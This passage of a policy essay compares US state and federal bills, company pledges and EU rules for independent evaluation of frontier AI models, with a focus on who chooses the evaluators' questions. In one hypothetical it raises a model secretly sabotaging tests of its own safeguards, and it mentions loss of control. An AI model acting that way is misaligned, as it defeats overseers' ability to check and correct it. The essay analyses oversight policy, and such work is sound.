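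The threat of losing a licence may be weak, because it depends largely on someone discovering a failure. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO that never looked beyond the developer's list could keep its licence for many years. The developer would also choose which IVO to hire, and could prefer one that asked for less.

The bill also sets an unusual standard for success. Protection is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and a developer could pass by arguing that the benefits were enormous. Evaluators have much less experience estimating benefits than testing whether a model can break into a network.

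The FRONTIER Act would leave many details to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this arrangement in its title and explains that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on outside audits of frontier developers. That would spare companies from conflicting rules, but it would also prevent states from trying a better list of questions if Congress got its list wrong.

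### How California narrowed its bill

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill let private bodies certify models as safe. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version gave a state commission the job of developing standards for assessing AI systems. The final law contains neither provision.

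Removing the presumption gave developers less reason to hire an IVO, but it also removed the danger of a lenient certificate helping them in court. Under the final law, the existence of an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Removing the commission's role in writing standards left more of the agenda to the market. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the state judges whether the applicants are competent. The state must take advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

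AB 1405's employment rules for auditors also became looser. An earlier version barred auditors from auditing a company they had worked for in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they take part in the audit, though it keeps a general ban on conflicts that would impair their independence. The AEF-1 checklist has a similar gap.

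### The September pledges and the Accenture agreement

Companies have moved faster than legislatures. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CNBC, 2026), but no law enforces it. It also does not specify how companies would pay evaluators, what access they would give them or whom the evaluators would report to.

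Anthropic had already announced the first embedded arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic asked them to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. These subjects are broad, and an evaluator who works among the staff can notice problems nobody would think to put in a contract. But Anthropic chose the subjects and the evaluator, and it pays Accenture directly.

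Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. It argued that the work was too urgent to wait, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying parts of the arrangement with their own funding. Its acknowledgement of these gaps leaves open whether Accenture may publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, which is the most important term for the public.

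Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation for safety, even if nobody at Faculty thinks about sales. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and argue that IVOs should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

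The new state laws might not prevent such an arrangement. Illinois forbids either side to have a "financial interest" in the other but does not define the term, so a court might read it as covering shares but not a sales partnership. California's AB 1405 fits better because it covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. But it does not require anyone to commission an audit, and Anthropic's agreement may not count as the kind of audit it covers.

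Accenture could in principle be blunter than the nonprofits, because a global consulting firm can survive losing a client. A small evaluator such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees according to CNBC, loses much of its purpose if it loses access to a leading developer. But Accenture has this advantage only if it doesn't need the evaluation contract to secure a more valuable sales partnership.

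The published terms of OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators cover staff contact and publication more than the choice of questions. Apollo, for example, cannot talk freely to unapproved staff or freely publish what employees tell it. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI can therefore discover an unexpected question but will often need the company's help to answer it publicly.

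### Licensed verifiers or insurers

The main case for licensed IVOs comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets". The government chooses the outcomes it wants, and private verifiers compete to find the best ways to check for them. Supporters argue that verifiers understand AI better than agencies do and can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed California's bills.

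AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that competition will work against safety if developers choose and pay the verifiers, because strict verifiers will lose customers. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a rival if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave risky mortgage securities top ratings, and investors believed the ratings. Government licensing of verifiers does not solve the problem by itself, because the government had also designated the rating agencies.

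Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate fund assign evaluators, who would record their questions, methods and evidence needs in a plan before testing begins. If the developer refused to provide something, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding records. These rules would protect a question once an evaluator had it, but lawmakers would still decide which risks qualified.

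AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance against harm from their models. An insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a danger, so it would want to know about risks the developer had never listed. It could charge more, or refuse cover, until someone had studied those risks, and governments would then not need to predict the right questions.

An insurer, however, has reason to study only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a disaster costing $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year for society but only $1 million for the insurer. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to spend more than about $1 million a year on prevention, even though society would gain from spending far more. Insurers also price risk from past claims, and there are hardly any for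 AI catastrophes. Insurance would work better for frequent, provable harms, such as those caused by a faulty medical tool, but the catastrophic-risk laws mostly leave these out. Insurance looks more like a supplement to licensed evaluators than a replacement for them.

### Research without permission

The proposals for IVOs and insurance still let an official or company commission the work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes protections for researchers who work without a commission. It examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside safety research. Their terms of service often prohibited necessary tests, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and they could suspend the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for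 a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research.

Security researchers who look for holes in ordinary software already have some protection, and the EU code extends part of it to AI evaluation. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release and not to retaliate against good-faith testing or the publication of results.

Of these proposals, a safe harbour gives researchers the most freedom to choose their questions, and it costs taxpayers almost nothing. Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be doing research, so the protection would need rules about disclosing dangerous findings. A greater weakness is that a safe harbour cannot give researchers access to unreleased models, internal records or versions without safeguards. They could therefore discover a new risk only after the public had been exposed to it.

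### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues write that the draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The risk would have to be great enough to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

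Both bills reserve emergency intervention for an imminent catastrophic risk, so they are closer on this point than the criticism suggests. They differ more in what happens before an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would regularly question whether a developer's framework was adequate, and the government could revoke the IVOs' licences. Without licensing, a developer would have more freedom to hire an evaluator that never raised the question. Anthropic can fairly answer that a court hearing protects companies from an administration with a grudge, a plausible worry after its dispute with the Pentagon.

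A high threshold for government action is also defensible if evaluators may still investigate smaller or less certain risks. The danger is that the threshold will also determine what evaluators test for. If only one kind of finding has legal consequences, companies will pay for tests that look for it, and evaluators will build those tests first. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same result for any job in which only one task is rewarded.

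### Employees who speak to outsiders

Evaluators often learn which questions to ask from someone inside the company. Several state laws now protect employees who report dangers, but mainly when they report to the government or their own managers.

California's *SB 53*, an earlier law on the most powerful models, bars developers from using rules or contracts to stop certain employees from making protected disclosures. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, update those employees every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. Connecticut bars developers from firing or penalising employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, according to Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such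 protection.

The Illinois law protects employees who speak to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover speaking to outside evaluators, even the auditor that the same law requires the company to hire. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a serious danger or has broken the law. A researcher who only thinks that METR should look at an odd result does not meet this condition.

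Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with evaluators, which the company disputes. Even if they are right, a law like Illinois's would not protect those conversations. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers who work for an auditor from retaliation by the auditor, but it gives no similar protection to the developer's staff.

Legislators have a reason to keep the list of people employees may tell short, since a right to tell any outside group would also protect people who leak valuable secrets. They could avoid that problem by adding only the company's own auditors and licensed IVOs, which must already keep information confidential. They could also protect employees who make good-faith suggestions about what to test, even if they don't believe a disaster is likely.

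### Studying a risk the developer has not listed

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether long conversations with a model change people's political views without their noticing. The developer's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025.

In Illinois, the auditor could not demand the necessary records, because changing someone's vote is not a catastrophic risk under the statute and the developer has made no promise about it. Nothing forbids the auditor from mentioning the gap in its report, but it would have no evidence to add. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would face the same obstacle. If the missing risk were catastrophic, such as a model secretly sabotaging the tests of its own safeguards, the IVO could call the framework inadequate, tell the government and recommend a correction.

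In California, the evaluator could apply for IVO status with persuasion tests as its speciality, but it would still need a client. If the developer declined, a school or newspaper whose chatbot runs on the model could hire the evaluator to study that chatbot. In Connecticut, the pilot would help only if the model's behaviour might break a state law on AI or privacy.

The question of whether a model harmfully manipulates people has the best chance of being studied in Europe. Every signatory of the EU code's safety chapter must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer could still choose a different evaluator, but the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a new danger, and the office can demand access to a model and appoint experts to test it. Emotional dependence on a model is not one of the four risks,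 so if the evaluator asked about that instead, the developer would be the first to judge whether the risk was serious enough to study.

An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI could raise the question with the people who built the model. That could be quicker than any legal procedure, but the company could legally refuse. With a safe harbour, a university team could recruit volunteers and run the study on the released model, but it would not have the developer's records of how millions of people use the model. An insurer would probably not pay for the study, because voters rarely win damages for being persuaded.

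In every regime, a law could help by extending the FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting limits of scope to questions outside the list of catastrophic risks. This would be a small change, since evaluators would report which questions a developer had refused, but the developer would not have to agree to any extra tests.
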